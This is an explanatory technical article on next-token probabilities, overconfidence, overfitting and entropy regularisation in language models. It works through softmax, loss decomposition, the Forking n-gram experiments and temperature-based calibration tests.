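# Overconfident output distributions, overfitting and entropy regularisation in language models

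## Next-token probabilities, entropy and overfitting

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. This probability may be spread over hundreds of tokens or concentrated almost entirely on one. A model is overconfident when the probabilities it gives its preferred tokens are higher than how often those tokens turn out to be right. According to an old argument in machine learning, ordinary training produces overconfidence, and overconfident models do worse on text outside their training data. The remedy that follows from this argument is entropy regularisation, which changes the training to favour spreading probability more widely.

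### From scores to probabilities

For each position the network computes one real number per vocabulary token, the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the total:

q(i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V))

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and V is the size of the vocabulary. If the logits are finite, the probabilities are all positive and sum to 1. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable.

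Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use a toy model that continues "So long and thanks for" with one of four tokens. Its logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. They then divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and sharpens the distribution, while one above 1 flattens it. The table gives their probabilities and the entropy calculated from the same logits (the next part defines entropy).

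| Temperature | all | the | your | that | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.21 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.00 |

The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. In the same textbook example, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77 after "all", so "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) adds a final factor for a special end-of-text token, since a model must also give some probability to stopping.

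Generating text also requires a method for picking tokens from these distributions, which is called decoding. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Beam search keeps several of the best partial sequences at each step and returns the complete one with the highest probability. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture slides describe it as an approximate search for the best sequence overall. Random decoding draws each token according to its probability. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Random sampling instead picks odd tokens too often, because the many improbable tokens have a substantial combined probability. The effect of flattening a distribution therefore depends on the decoding method. Slight flattening may leave the top token, and so the greedy output, unchanged, but it always makes random draws more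 varied.

### Loss, perplexity and entropy

Language models are trained to minimise the cross-entropy loss. At each position, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In the toy example at temperature 1, the loss is about 0.8 nats if the text continues with "all" and about 2.5 nats if it continues with "that". The loss on a text is the average over its positions. Perplexity is the exponential of this average. Singh (2023), in *Natural Language Processing*, defines it equivalently as the Nth root of the inverse probability of a test set of N tokens. A model that always spreads its probability evenly over four tokens, one of which is the correct next token, has a perplexity of 4.

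Entropy uses a similar formula for a different purpose. It is the average negative log-probability of a distribution under itself:

H(q) = −Σ q(i) log q(i)

Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are, regardless of which token actually occurs, so a model can have low entropy and be wrong. At temperature 0.1, the toy distribution has an entropy of only 0.19 nats, but if the next word is "your", the loss at that position is about 11 nats. With the flat distribution, the loss would be 1.39 nats.

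The largest possible entropy is log V, which a model reaches when all V tokens are equally probable. Dividing by that maximum gives the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, report normalised entropy because their translation systems use vocabularies of different sizes. A model with a low normalised entropy can still have several plausible tokens at a typical position. With 50,000 tokens, the maximum is 10.8 nats, so a normalised entropy of 0.1 means about 1.1 nats, roughly the entropy of a fair choice among three tokens.

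A model can easily reach a low loss on its training text without predicting new text well, so researchers also measure its loss on text kept out of training, called the held-out loss. A model is overfitting when its training loss keeps falling but its held-out loss stops falling or starts to rise. Cotterell and colleagues informally describe the cause as reliance on spurious relationships in the training data that are unlikely to hold elsewhere. Regularisation is any change to the learning procedure that aims to improve performance on new data, even if it worsens the fit to the training data.

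Many of the early experiments concern machine translation, which is usually scored with BLEU. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a system's translation shares with a human reference translation, and penalises translations that are too short. It is commonly reported on a scale from 0 to 100.

### What the training loss rewards

The case against peaked distributions starts from an identity. Take one context, meaning a particular stretch of preceding text, and let p be the empirical distribution: the frequencies with which each token followed that context in the training data. The average loss of a model q on that context splits into two parts:

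cross-entropy(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)), which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The first term depends only on the data, so minimising the cross-entropy loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the empirical distribution. It follows, as *LLM Biases* (2026) proves in a lemma, that the best predictor for a fixed context is the histogram of the outcomes observed there.

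That result implies a peaked output distribution only where the next-token distribution in the corpus is itself peaked. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the context "She is excellent at her role as a", which could continue with "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother". Suppose a corpus contains this context ten times, followed by "doctor" five times, "lawyer" three times and the other two once each. The loss is lowest, at 1.17 nats, when the model's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. A model that put 0.9 on "doctor" would have a higher training loss. But suppose the corpus contains the context only once, followed by "doctor". The empirical distribution then puts all its probability on one token, so the lowest possible loss is zero, and the model can always reduce its loss by moving more probability to "doctor".

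Outside duplicated documents and boilerplate, almost every long context in a language model's training text is unique, so its empirical next-token distribution is a single observed token. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) provide good evidence of this in *Infini-gram*. They indexed 360 billion tokens of training text, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with their held-out text. For each position in the held-out documents, they then found the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that occurred anywhere in the index. The median run was six tokens long, whereas a language model conditions on hundreds or thousands of tokens.

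The same study shows the effect of treating those frequencies as the true probabilities. At more than half of the positions, only one token had ever followed the matching run, and that token was the correct continuation 75% of the time, which makes it informative but not certain. In the other 25% of these cases, the counting model gave the correct token a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite. Liu and colleagues did not compute a perplexity for the counting model alone. They mixed its estimates with those of neural models, which reduced the neural models' perplexity by up to 73%.

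Unlike this counting model, a neural network uses one set of parameters for all contexts, so evidence from one context affects predictions in others. Thrampoulidis also objects to treating every context as unique, because short contexts recur with different successors, and a corpus in which none did would be "essentially improbable". For a linear model on top of fixed representations of the contexts, Thrampoulidis derives two conditions under which training can approach the lowest loss the data allow. Some setting of the weights has to reproduce the observed odds among the tokens that followed each context, and some direction in the space of weights has to separate those tokens from the ones that never followed it. If both hold, the loss approaches its minimum as the weights grow without limit, but never reaches it, because softmax cannot output a zero. In effect, these conditions require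 enough parameters relative to the data. A network too small to meet them has to compromise between contexts, so training pushes it less strongly towards certainty.

### The argument and its premises

The worry first took this form in image classification, in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy et al., 2015). When each training image has one correct label, the likelihood of that label is highest when its probability is 1. No finite logits achieve this, so training keeps pushing the correct logit further above the rest. Szegedy and colleagues saw two problems. A model that learns to give every training label a probability of 1 is not guaranteed to generalise. Large gaps between logits also make the network slow to adapt, because the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which always lies between −1 and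 1. Their remedy was label smoothing, which trains the model towards a target that gives a small share of the probability to the other labels.

In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) call a network overconfident when it places all its probability on a single class in the training set, and say this is often a symptom of overfitting. They argue that the probabilities of wrong answers also matter, because they indicate how the network will generalise. For example, if two networks both correctly identify a picture of a BMW, one that gives "Audi" a probability of one in a thousand and "carrot" one in a billion is better than one with those two figures swapped. Their confidence penalty subtracts a multiple of the output entropy from the loss, and they tested it on language modelling, translation and speech recognition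 as well as images.

Meister and colleagues then argued that overfitting in text generation can appear as peakiness, where the model puts most of the probability on very few candidates, and that "while this overconfidence improves training loss, it hurts generalization". Regularisers that encourage higher entropy target this overconfidence directly. The relevant entropy is that of the model's distribution over complete texts, which can't be computed by brute force because a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of just twenty tokens. In practice, Meister and colleagues approximate this by regularising the next-token distribution at each position.

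Laid out in full, the argument rests on four premises:

1. Training on cross-entropy loss rewards peaked distributions.
2. Peakedness beyond what the evidence supports hurts predictions on new text.
3. Token-level entropy is an adequate handle on the entropy of the model as a whole.
4. Raising entropy improves generalisation.

The claims about training, harm and token-level entropy need separate support, because any one of them could be false while the others are true. The claim about training is almost provable for contexts that occur once, but false for contexts that recur with different next tokens. The claim about harm depends on the qualifier "beyond what the evidence supports", because low entropy is not a fault when, for example, a model puts nearly all its probability on "2" after "The square root of 4 is". The claim about token-level entropy is about an approximation that might be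 good for some models and poor for others.

If peaked outputs are a "symptom" of overfitting, as the 2017 paper puts it, raising entropy could flatten them while the network still memorises accidental features of its training data. It could also help by changing what the network learns during training. But a regulariser that acts at every position also flattens distributions that should be sharp. The argument from the training loss cannot establish which of these effects dominates, so the fourth premise has to be tested by experiment.

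### Three meanings of generalisation

Those experiments have not all measured the same thing. One tradition means held-out loss, or equivalently perplexity: how much probability the model gives to real text that it did not train on. Another means a task score such as BLEU or the share of correct answers, which depends on the decoding method as well as the distribution. Recent work on reasoning models often cares about coverage over many samples, and measures it by pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled answers is correct. (The word has a second use. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) calls the cross-entropy loss itself a coverage metric, because a low loss requires the model to put probability on as much of the reference distribution as possible.)

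A hypothetical example shows how these measures can rank the same two models differently. One model puts all its probability on a single answer to each problem and is right on 60% of them. The other gives the correct answer a probability of one half on every problem. With one random sample per problem, the first model scores 60% and the second 50%. With ten samples, where one correct answer is enough, the first still scores 60% because all its samples are the same, while the second scores 99.9%. The first model's held-out loss is infinite because it gave the correct answer zero probability on 40% of the problems.

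The higher-entropy translation models that Meister and colleagues trained generally got better BLEU scores under beam search. However, they often assigned lower probability to the reference translations, and they did much worse when their output was sampled randomly.

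## Why concentrating probability lowers training loss and can raise held-out loss

Meister and colleagues' claim that overconfidence improves training loss but hurts generalisation rests on how a training step moves probability between tokens. The gradient on each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is one-hot, with 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for every other. A training step therefore raises the observed token's logit and lowers each other token's logit in proportion to the probability the model gave that other token.

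If the text continues the toy model's prompt, "So long and thanks for", with "all", a step of size 1 acting directly on the four logits raises the logit of "all" by 0.56 and lowers those of "the", "your" and "that" by 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.64, and that of "the" falls from 0.33 to 0.20. Nothing in the text marked "the" as a mistake, but it lost probability because the total must stay at 1. It lost the most because it had been the most probable alternative. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) contrasts this implicit suppression with reinforcement learning, which often penalises wrong choices explicitly.

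The gradient on the observed token's logit shrinks as the token's probability approaches 1, but it never reaches zero. At a probability of 0.99, it is still −0.01. If several tokens follow the same context in the training text, their updates oppose each other and balance when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a token never follows the context, no update there raises its logit, so every pass over the data lowers it.

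### Logits that grow without limit

If a model already gives the observed token the highest logit at every training position, multiplying all the logits by any constant above 1 widens that token's lead and lowers the training loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analysed this situation for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They proved that if the data are linearly separable, meaning that some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit. The weights grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, and the training loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

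The same growth in the weights raises the loss on a held-out example that the model gets wrong. A wrong label has the highest logit, so larger weights widen its lead over the correct label, and the loss rises in proportion. Soudry and colleagues proved for two-class problems that if the classifier towards which training converges gets even one held-out example wrong, the held-out loss eventually grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of training steps.

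Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes over its data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but the share of held-out images misclassified fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They concluded that the rising loss did not mean the model was getting worse, and they advised watching the error rate instead. That advice suits a classifier whose users see only the top label. A rising held-out loss is harder to dismiss in a language model that generates text by random sampling, because sampling uses all of the model's probabilities and many positions in a text have no single right answer.

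Thrampoulidis extended the result to next-token prediction with a linear model, where one context can have several observed continuations. When the two conditions for approaching the lowest loss hold, the part of the weights that fits the observed odds settles at finite values, and only the part that separates seen tokens from unseen ones grows without limit. Scaling a separating direction by a factor γ caps the probability of each unseen token at e^(−γ). Under these conditions, training makes the model arbitrarily certain that the next token will be one of the continuations it has seen, without making it arbitrarily certain which one.

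### Two equally likely continuations

Suppose only two tokens, C and D, can follow a context, and they are equally likely. The training text contains the context once, followed by C. The training loss here depends only on the probability the model gives C, while the expected held-out loss is the average of the losses on C and D.

| Model's probability of C | Training loss (nats) | Held-out loss (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
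|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1.204 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 2.308 | 0.056 |

Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 saves less than 0.1 nats of training loss and adds 1.1 nats of held-out loss. If g is the gap between the two logits, the losses are:

training loss = log(1 + e^(−g))

held-out loss = g/2 + log(1 + e^(−g))

As g grows, the term that the two losses share shrinks towards zero, while the extra g/2 in the held-out loss keeps rising. With steps of size 1 on the two logits, starting from equal probabilities, the model's top probability passes 0.9 after five updates, 0.99 after about 50 and 0.999 after about 500. Most of the fall in training loss therefore comes early, and later repetitions mainly raise held-out loss.

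The effect of concentrating probability on C on held-out loss depends on the true distribution. If C followed this context 99% of the time, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.99 would lower the held-out loss from 0.693 to 0.056. The gradient from a single observation of C is the same whatever the true distribution is.

More observations help, but a finite sample can still be unrepresentative. Suppose the context occurs four times, three times with C and once with D. The best fit to the training data gives C a probability of 0.75, with a training loss of 0.562 and a held-out loss of 0.837, which is 0.144 nats worse than the ideal. The error is bounded because the one occurrence of D keeps the gap between the logits finite. If all four observations agree, which has a probability of one in eight, the error is again unbounded.

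### The Forking experiments

In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a strong form of this effect in language models that train repeatedly on the same text. They found it by accident when an AI agent was searching for improvements to NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models. The agent had added lookup tables for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. When the training text began to repeat, the training loss kept falling while the held-out loss stalled or rose, so the two curves forked. Disabling the tables removed the split.

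For controlled experiments, Yu and colleagues used a transformer with eight layers and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. One table stored a learned vector for each bigram, meaning the current token and the one before it, and another stored one for each trigram. The network added these vectors to its representation of the current token. A hash function assigned each bigram or trigram to one of about a million rows in its table, so some shared a vector. A pass over the training text took 337 updates and covered about 50 million tokens. The tables' learning rate was 128 times that of the rest of the network. Yu and colleagues chose the training settings to produce a clear effect quickly, so the size of the effect is not typical of ordinary training.

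With both tables, the gap between held-out and training loss was −0.06 nats at the end of the first pass, 1.20 after the second, 2.73 after the third and 3.92 after the fourth. After 20 passes, the gap was 12.7 and the held-out loss was 12.8. A model that gave all 8,192 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 9.0, so the trained model did worse on held-out data than uniform guessing. The gap jumped at the start of each pass, but these jumps made up only about 28% of its growth from the second pass to the sixth.

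Adding the tables lowered the model's entropy, as the argument about peaked distributions predicts, and made the model less accurate. Near the end of the third pass, the model with tables had an average entropy of 2.93 nats and a loss of 5.26 on held-out text. The same network without tables had an entropy of 3.59 nats and a loss of 3.58.

### Rare contexts and unseen continuations

The gap was largest for contexts that appeared only a few times in the training text. For bigrams, it shrank by about 44% with each tenfold increase in the context's frequency, over three orders of magnitude. Yu and colleagues tested whether the tables' entries for rare contexts were responsible by switching them off from the second pass onwards. Without the entries for contexts that occurred eight times or fewer, the excess gap over the plain network shrank by about 72% by the end of the third pass. Switching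 off the entries for contexts that occurred 200 times or more left the gap almost unchanged.

A rare context has had few chances to show what can follow it. Yu and colleagues call a held-out token a novel continuation if its context occurred in training but that token never followed it there. The token itself may be common. For bigrams and trigrams that occurred once in training, 79% and 78% of held-out continuations were novel. The gap at a given context frequency F then splits into two parts:

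gap(F) = f(F) × D(F) + (1 − f(F)) × S(F)

Here f(F) is the share of novel continuations, D(F) is the held-out loss on them minus the training loss, and S(F) is the same difference for continuations that appeared in training.

The share f(F) can be estimated from the training text alone with the Good-Turing method. For contexts seen ten times, the estimated chance that the next token will be new is calculated from contexts seen eleven times. It is the proportion of their occurrences whose next token followed that context only once. If any one of these occurrences were removed, its next token would be new relative to the remaining ten. In Yu and colleagues' corpus, the estimates were between 86% and 94% of the measured rates, so they tracked the effect of frequency well but were somewhat too low.

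For bigrams, the share of novel continuations fell with frequency at nearly the same rate as the gap. Frequency alone doesn't explain the gap, because it also varied among bigrams that had all occurred exactly four times. It was 3.2 nats where about 25% of continuations were novel and 6.0 nats where 80% were. Some of that difference could arise because contexts with many novel continuations are also less predictable to begin with. The match was weaker for trigrams, where the gap fell about twice as steeply with frequency as novelty did.

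### How repetition crowds out alternatives

Missing continuations explain which positions are vulnerable, but not why the gap keeps growing. The training text is the same on every pass, and so is the share of novel continuations. Yu and colleagues propose that repetition crowds out the alternatives through the softmax update. If C is the only token seen after a context and u is any unseen token, an idealised step of size η on the logits multiplies the odds of C over u by:

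exp[η(1 − q(C) + q(u))]

This factor is always above 1, so each pass makes every unseen token less likely relative to C, even though there is no new evidence.

Their measurements fit this account. Over the first three passes, the held-out loss on novel continuations of bigrams rose from 7.5 to 9.0 nats in the model with tables. In one example, "petting your" was followed once by "dog" and never by "cat" in the training text, but by both in the held-out text. From the first pass to the fifth, the model with tables raised the probability of "dog" and lowered that of "cat".

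In a more direct test, Yu and colleagues removed the repetition for a random 2% of the trigram contexts in the training text by dropping the loss on the tokens that followed them during the second pass. The network still read those tokens as input, and all its parameters continued to train. The average gap for the chosen contexts grew by 1.018 nats during the pass with normal training and by 0.007 nats with their loss removed. For a second random group that kept its loss, the gap grew by 0.997 and 0.998 nats in the two runs. The growth in the average gap therefore came from repeated training on each context itself, not from training on the other 98% of contexts.

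In the run with the loss removed, the gap for individual contexts still changed by 0.71 nats on average, but rises in some contexts offset falls in others. Updates from elsewhere changed these predictions without making them systematically more overconfident.

Two other changes suggest that the gap requires a separate, stable representation for each context. When Yu and colleagues reassigned contexts to different table rows at the start of every repeated pass, the gap after 1,000 updates was only 0.07 nats, compared with 2.72 normally. This did not repair the model, whose held-out loss was still 4.37. Freezing the tables after the first pass left a gap of 3.45. The tables had already learned to tell contexts apart, so the rest of the network could fit the repeated continuations without further changes to them.

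### Larger corpora and continued training

More text made the effect much milder. Yu and colleagues trained a model with only the trigram table for three passes on each of 20 corpus sizes, from 6 million to 994 million tokens. The gaps after the second and third passes fell by more than a factor of ten across this range, to 0.13 and 0.22 nats for the largest corpus. A larger corpus shows more of each context's possible continuations. It also makes more contexts share each row of a fixed-size table, so any one context is harder to memorise. This experiment does not separate the two causes.

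They then continued training the model trained on the largest corpus, this time on small datasets, as developers often do after pre-training. The model made five passes over each of three datasets, which contained text like its original training data, programming examples and worked mathematics respectively. The fourth dataset, made up of mathematics problems with checkable answers, was so small that the model saw it about 43 times. The trigram table continued to learn in one set of runs and stayed frozen in the other.

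| Dataset | Held-out loss, table learning | Gap, table learning | Held-out loss, table frozen | Gap, table frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text like the original | 4.38 | 2.46 | 3.37 | 0.34 |
| Programming examples | 1.54 | 0.92 | 1.30 | 0.20 |
| Worked mathematics | 1.37 | 0.68 | 1.20 | 0.16 |
| Problems with checkable answers | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

All figures are in nats. Freezing the table lowered the held-out loss on every dataset, but a gap remained, especially on the dataset with the most repetition. Yu and colleagues present the problems with checkable answers as a stand-in for reinforcement learning, which also reuses the same prompts many times. The comparison is loose because these runs used the ordinary next-token loss on fixed text, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. The runs also don't show how a network without a table would behave under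 the same treatment.

Yu and colleagues also found the effect outside the simple test network, in a 12-layer model trained with Engram, a more elaborate n-gram memory that is part of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. After nearly six passes, the model's gap was 3.32 nats, and switching off the memory for contexts that occurred 100 times or fewer reduced the gap to 0.82. They could not complete a comparison run without the memory because training became numerically unstable.

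### Why the plain network was largely spared

Most language models have no n-gram table, and the plain network in the Forking experiments barely showed the effect. After 2,000 updates, or nearly six passes, its gap was 0.23 nats, compared with 5.68 with both tables. Repetition even improved its predictions of novel continuations, lowering its held-out loss on them from 6.9 to 5.6 nats over the first three passes, while the loss of the model with tables rose. The plain network increased the probability of both "dog" and "cat" after "petting your", although "cat" never followed that phrase in training.

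The update on a single context cannot explain this, because it always lowers the probability of the unseen token relative to the seen one. But a real network does not adjust the logits of each context separately. It adjusts parameters that many contexts share. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, sets out a formula from earlier work for how a small update on context x changes the log-probabilities in another context x′:

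change at x′ ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x)

G(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at x, equal to the predicted probabilities minus the target. A(x′) converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. K(x′, x) measures how much the logits in the two contexts depend on the same parameters in the same way. If K is close to zero, training on x barely changes the predictions at x′. If K is large, a training example in which "cat" follows a similar phrase also raises the probability of "cat" after "petting your". Training a table with a separate row for each context at a very high learning rate can fit one context with little effect on the others.

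The experiment on 2% of contexts supports this explanation. Yu and colleagues removed the loss on some contexts, yet over the next three passes the plain network's probability on continuations seen in training still rose from 0.22 to 0.39 for those contexts. It reached 0.41 for contexts that kept their loss, so almost all of the improvement came from training on other contexts. With the tables, the probability fell from 0.43 to 0.40 for contexts without their own loss and reached 0.69 for the rest. The plain network's probability on continuations that appeared only in the held-out text also rose, from 0.013 to 0.06.

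However, shared parameters can preserve probability for unseen continuations only until the network fits the training text very closely. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, trained a small transformer on simple children's stories until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the lowest value the data allowed. Contexts followed by the same set of tokens had representations that pointed in nearly the same direction, so the network did pool related contexts. But a loss that close to the minimum leaves almost no probability for unseen continuations.

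Mixture-of-experts models provide further evidence on sharing. A router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, or experts, so each expert learns from only part of the text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these models with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Dense models with 80 million parameters could train on the same text eight times with little damage. Mixture-of-experts models that used as many parameters per token began to get worse at four repetitions, and did worse than the dense models at 32. Routing settled early, so each expert was trained on much the same small share of the text on every pass, much as a table row is repeatedly updated on the same contexts. But these models also have more parameters in total, and the damage grew with that total. The effect of repetition on a dense model with 200 million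 parameters fell between its effects on two mixtures with totals of 158 and 244 million. Greater capacity to memorise might therefore explain the result even without the division into experts.

Plain networks do overfit when the data are scarce enough. In the Forking experiments, the plain network's held-out loss reached its minimum of 3.31 nats after seven passes and rose to 3.56 after 20. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports a much sharper rise on a corpus of Korean web text with only 7.4 million tokens. Baseline models with 134 and 336 million parameters reached their lowest held-out loss after about five passes, and by pass 32 their losses had risen by 2.8 and 2.7 nats respectively. Memorisation by itself does not show that overfitting has begun. *Memorization Without Overfitting*, by Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), found that larger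 language models can memorise more of their training data before they overfit.

When overfitting begins, it is concentrated on tokens where several continuations are plausible. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) continued training a pre-trained model on about 100 million tokens of mathematical text for up to 180 passes. They used the original model's confidence to select the most predictable half of the held-out tokens and the least predictable quarter. Loss on the predictable tokens quickly fell to nearly zero and stayed there, while loss on the least predictable ones fell at first and then rose markedly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training that increasingly reinforces tokens the model already predicts well. Crowding-out would produce the same curves, since a model can become almost certain of a token that has no real alternatives without raising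 held-out loss.

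## Telling overconfidence from justified certainty

The entropy of a model's output distribution does not show whether its confidence is justified. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is 0.056 nats whether the preferred token is right 99% of the time, which makes the probabilities exactly correct, or only half the time, which makes the model seriously overconfident.

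Low entropy, overconfidence, poor calibration and overfitting are different properties, though discussions of peaked distributions often conflate them. A model is poorly calibrated when its probabilities don't match how often the predicted outcomes occur, whether it is overconfident or underconfident. When the next token is predictable, a distribution can have low entropy without any of the other three properties. Overconfidence can also occur without overfitting, as when a model trained only on news is overconfident about poetry.

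### Measuring calibration

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a classifier's confidence as the probability it gives its top label. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every p, its predictions with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. For example, 80 out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be right.

Their main measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the sizes of these differences:

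ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. If 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.90 and accuracy of 0.80, and the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.60 and accuracy of 0.65, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The ECE has several weaknesses as a measure of overconfidence. Taking absolute values discards the direction of the error, so the 8% above mixes overconfidence with underconfidence. The measure also ignores every token except the top one. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) adds that binned estimates are biased and that estimation is even harder with many classes. A low ECE also does not make a model useful. A model that ignored the context and always predicted the overall token frequencies would have an ECE near zero and a very high loss.

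### A test from the slope of the loss

A more direct check is whether flattening the model's distributions would lower its held-out loss. Raise every probability to a power b and rescale so that the results sum to 1:

q_b(i) = q(i)^b / Σⱼ q(j)^b

This is the same as dividing the logits by a temperature of 1/b, so a b below 1 flattens the distribution and a b above 1 sharpens it. If y is the token that occurs, the loss at that position is:

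L(b) = −b log q(y) + log Σⱼ q(j)^b

Its derivative with respect to b is:

L′(b) = −log q(y) + Σⱼ q_b(j) log q(j)

At b = 1, the first term is the model's ordinary loss and the second is minus its entropy. Averaging over the held-out positions gives the test:

slope at b = 1: held-out cross-entropy − average entropy on the same contexts

If the loss exceeds the entropy, the slope is positive, so a slightly smaller b lowers the loss and the model is overconfident on balance. If the entropy exceeds the loss, slightly sharpening the distribution lowers the loss.

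In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that L is convex in b, so the sign of the slope at b = 1 always shows which direction the best temperature lies in. At any other b, the slope is the rescaled model's loss minus its entropy, all divided by b, so the loss and entropy are equal at the best temperature. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted such a power to binary predictions and treated b = 1 as the hypothesis that they were well calibrated. Cox wrote that the "probabilities vary too much" if the fitted b is below 1.

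The table applies the test to the model that gives its preferred token a probability of 0.99.

| How often the preferred token is right | Held-out loss (nats) | Entropy (nats) | Loss minus entropy | Change that lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.308 | 0.056 | 2.252 | Flattening |
| 99% | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | None |
| 100% | 0.010 | 0.056 | −0.046 | Sharpening |

Convexity also limits how much flattening can reduce the loss. A convex curve never drops below its tangent, so the loss at any b between 0 and 1 is at least the original loss minus the original difference. This lower bound equals the model's original entropy. In the first row, flattening could reduce the loss by at most 2.252 nats, and the best available choice, equal probabilities, reduces it by 1.615.

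In the Forking experiments, the model with n-gram tables had a held-out loss of 5.26 nats and an entropy of 2.93 nats near the end of its third pass, so it was very overconfident. The plain network's loss and entropy were practically equal, at 3.58 and 3.59 nats. Flattening the output distribution of the model with tables could reduce its loss by up to 2.33 nats, but these figures don't show whether flattening would achieve the 1.68-nat reduction needed to match the plain network.

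### The same test on whole texts

In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) proved a related result for complete texts. They raised the probability of each whole sequence to a power, then rescaled the results to sum to one. At the power that gives the lowest loss on human text, the adjusted model's loss per word equals its entropy per word. The calculation is impractical because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible sequence.

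When entropy is averaged over text that the model generates itself, the result is the opposite, with entropy higher than the loss on human text. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 had a loss of 3.17 nats on human text (a perplexity of 23.7), while its entropy on its own long generations was 4.11 nats per word (61.2 when exponentiated). The other three models that Braverman and colleagues measured also had higher entropy than loss.

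These results are compatible with good calibration at each position. Entropy started near the level of the loss and rose as the generated text grew longer, because the model was continuing its own increasingly odd output. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* reports the same excess of entropy over loss for models with up to 72 billion parameters. Lowering the temperature at each position reduced the entropy of the models' generations but raised their loss on human text. Since the loss is convex in b, these models could not have been markedly underconfident about human text, even though their own long texts became erratic.

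### Why entropy falls along with training loss

The derivation holds for any set of texts, including the training set. Training can adjust b, because multiplying the weights of the model's last layer by a constant multiplies all its logits by that constant. Once no such rescaling would lower the training loss, the slope is zero and the training loss equals the average entropy on the training contexts. For example, a model with a training loss of 0.1 nats then has an average entropy of 0.1 nats on those contexts.

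The equality is only approximate during training, and regularisers that shrink the weights or change the targets shift it. When the logits grow without limit, no finite scale is best. Even so, a model can't fit its training text very closely and remain uncertain about it.

Whether this makes the model overconfident depends on how well the fit generalises to new text. Berta and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a network separates the training examples so well that only very confident predictions match its high training accuracy. The network is then overconfident on test data, where it is less accurate. The Forking model with tables fits this pattern. Its training loss near the end of the third pass was about 2.5 nats, not far below its entropy on held-out text, so it was almost as certain on new text as on text it had seen.

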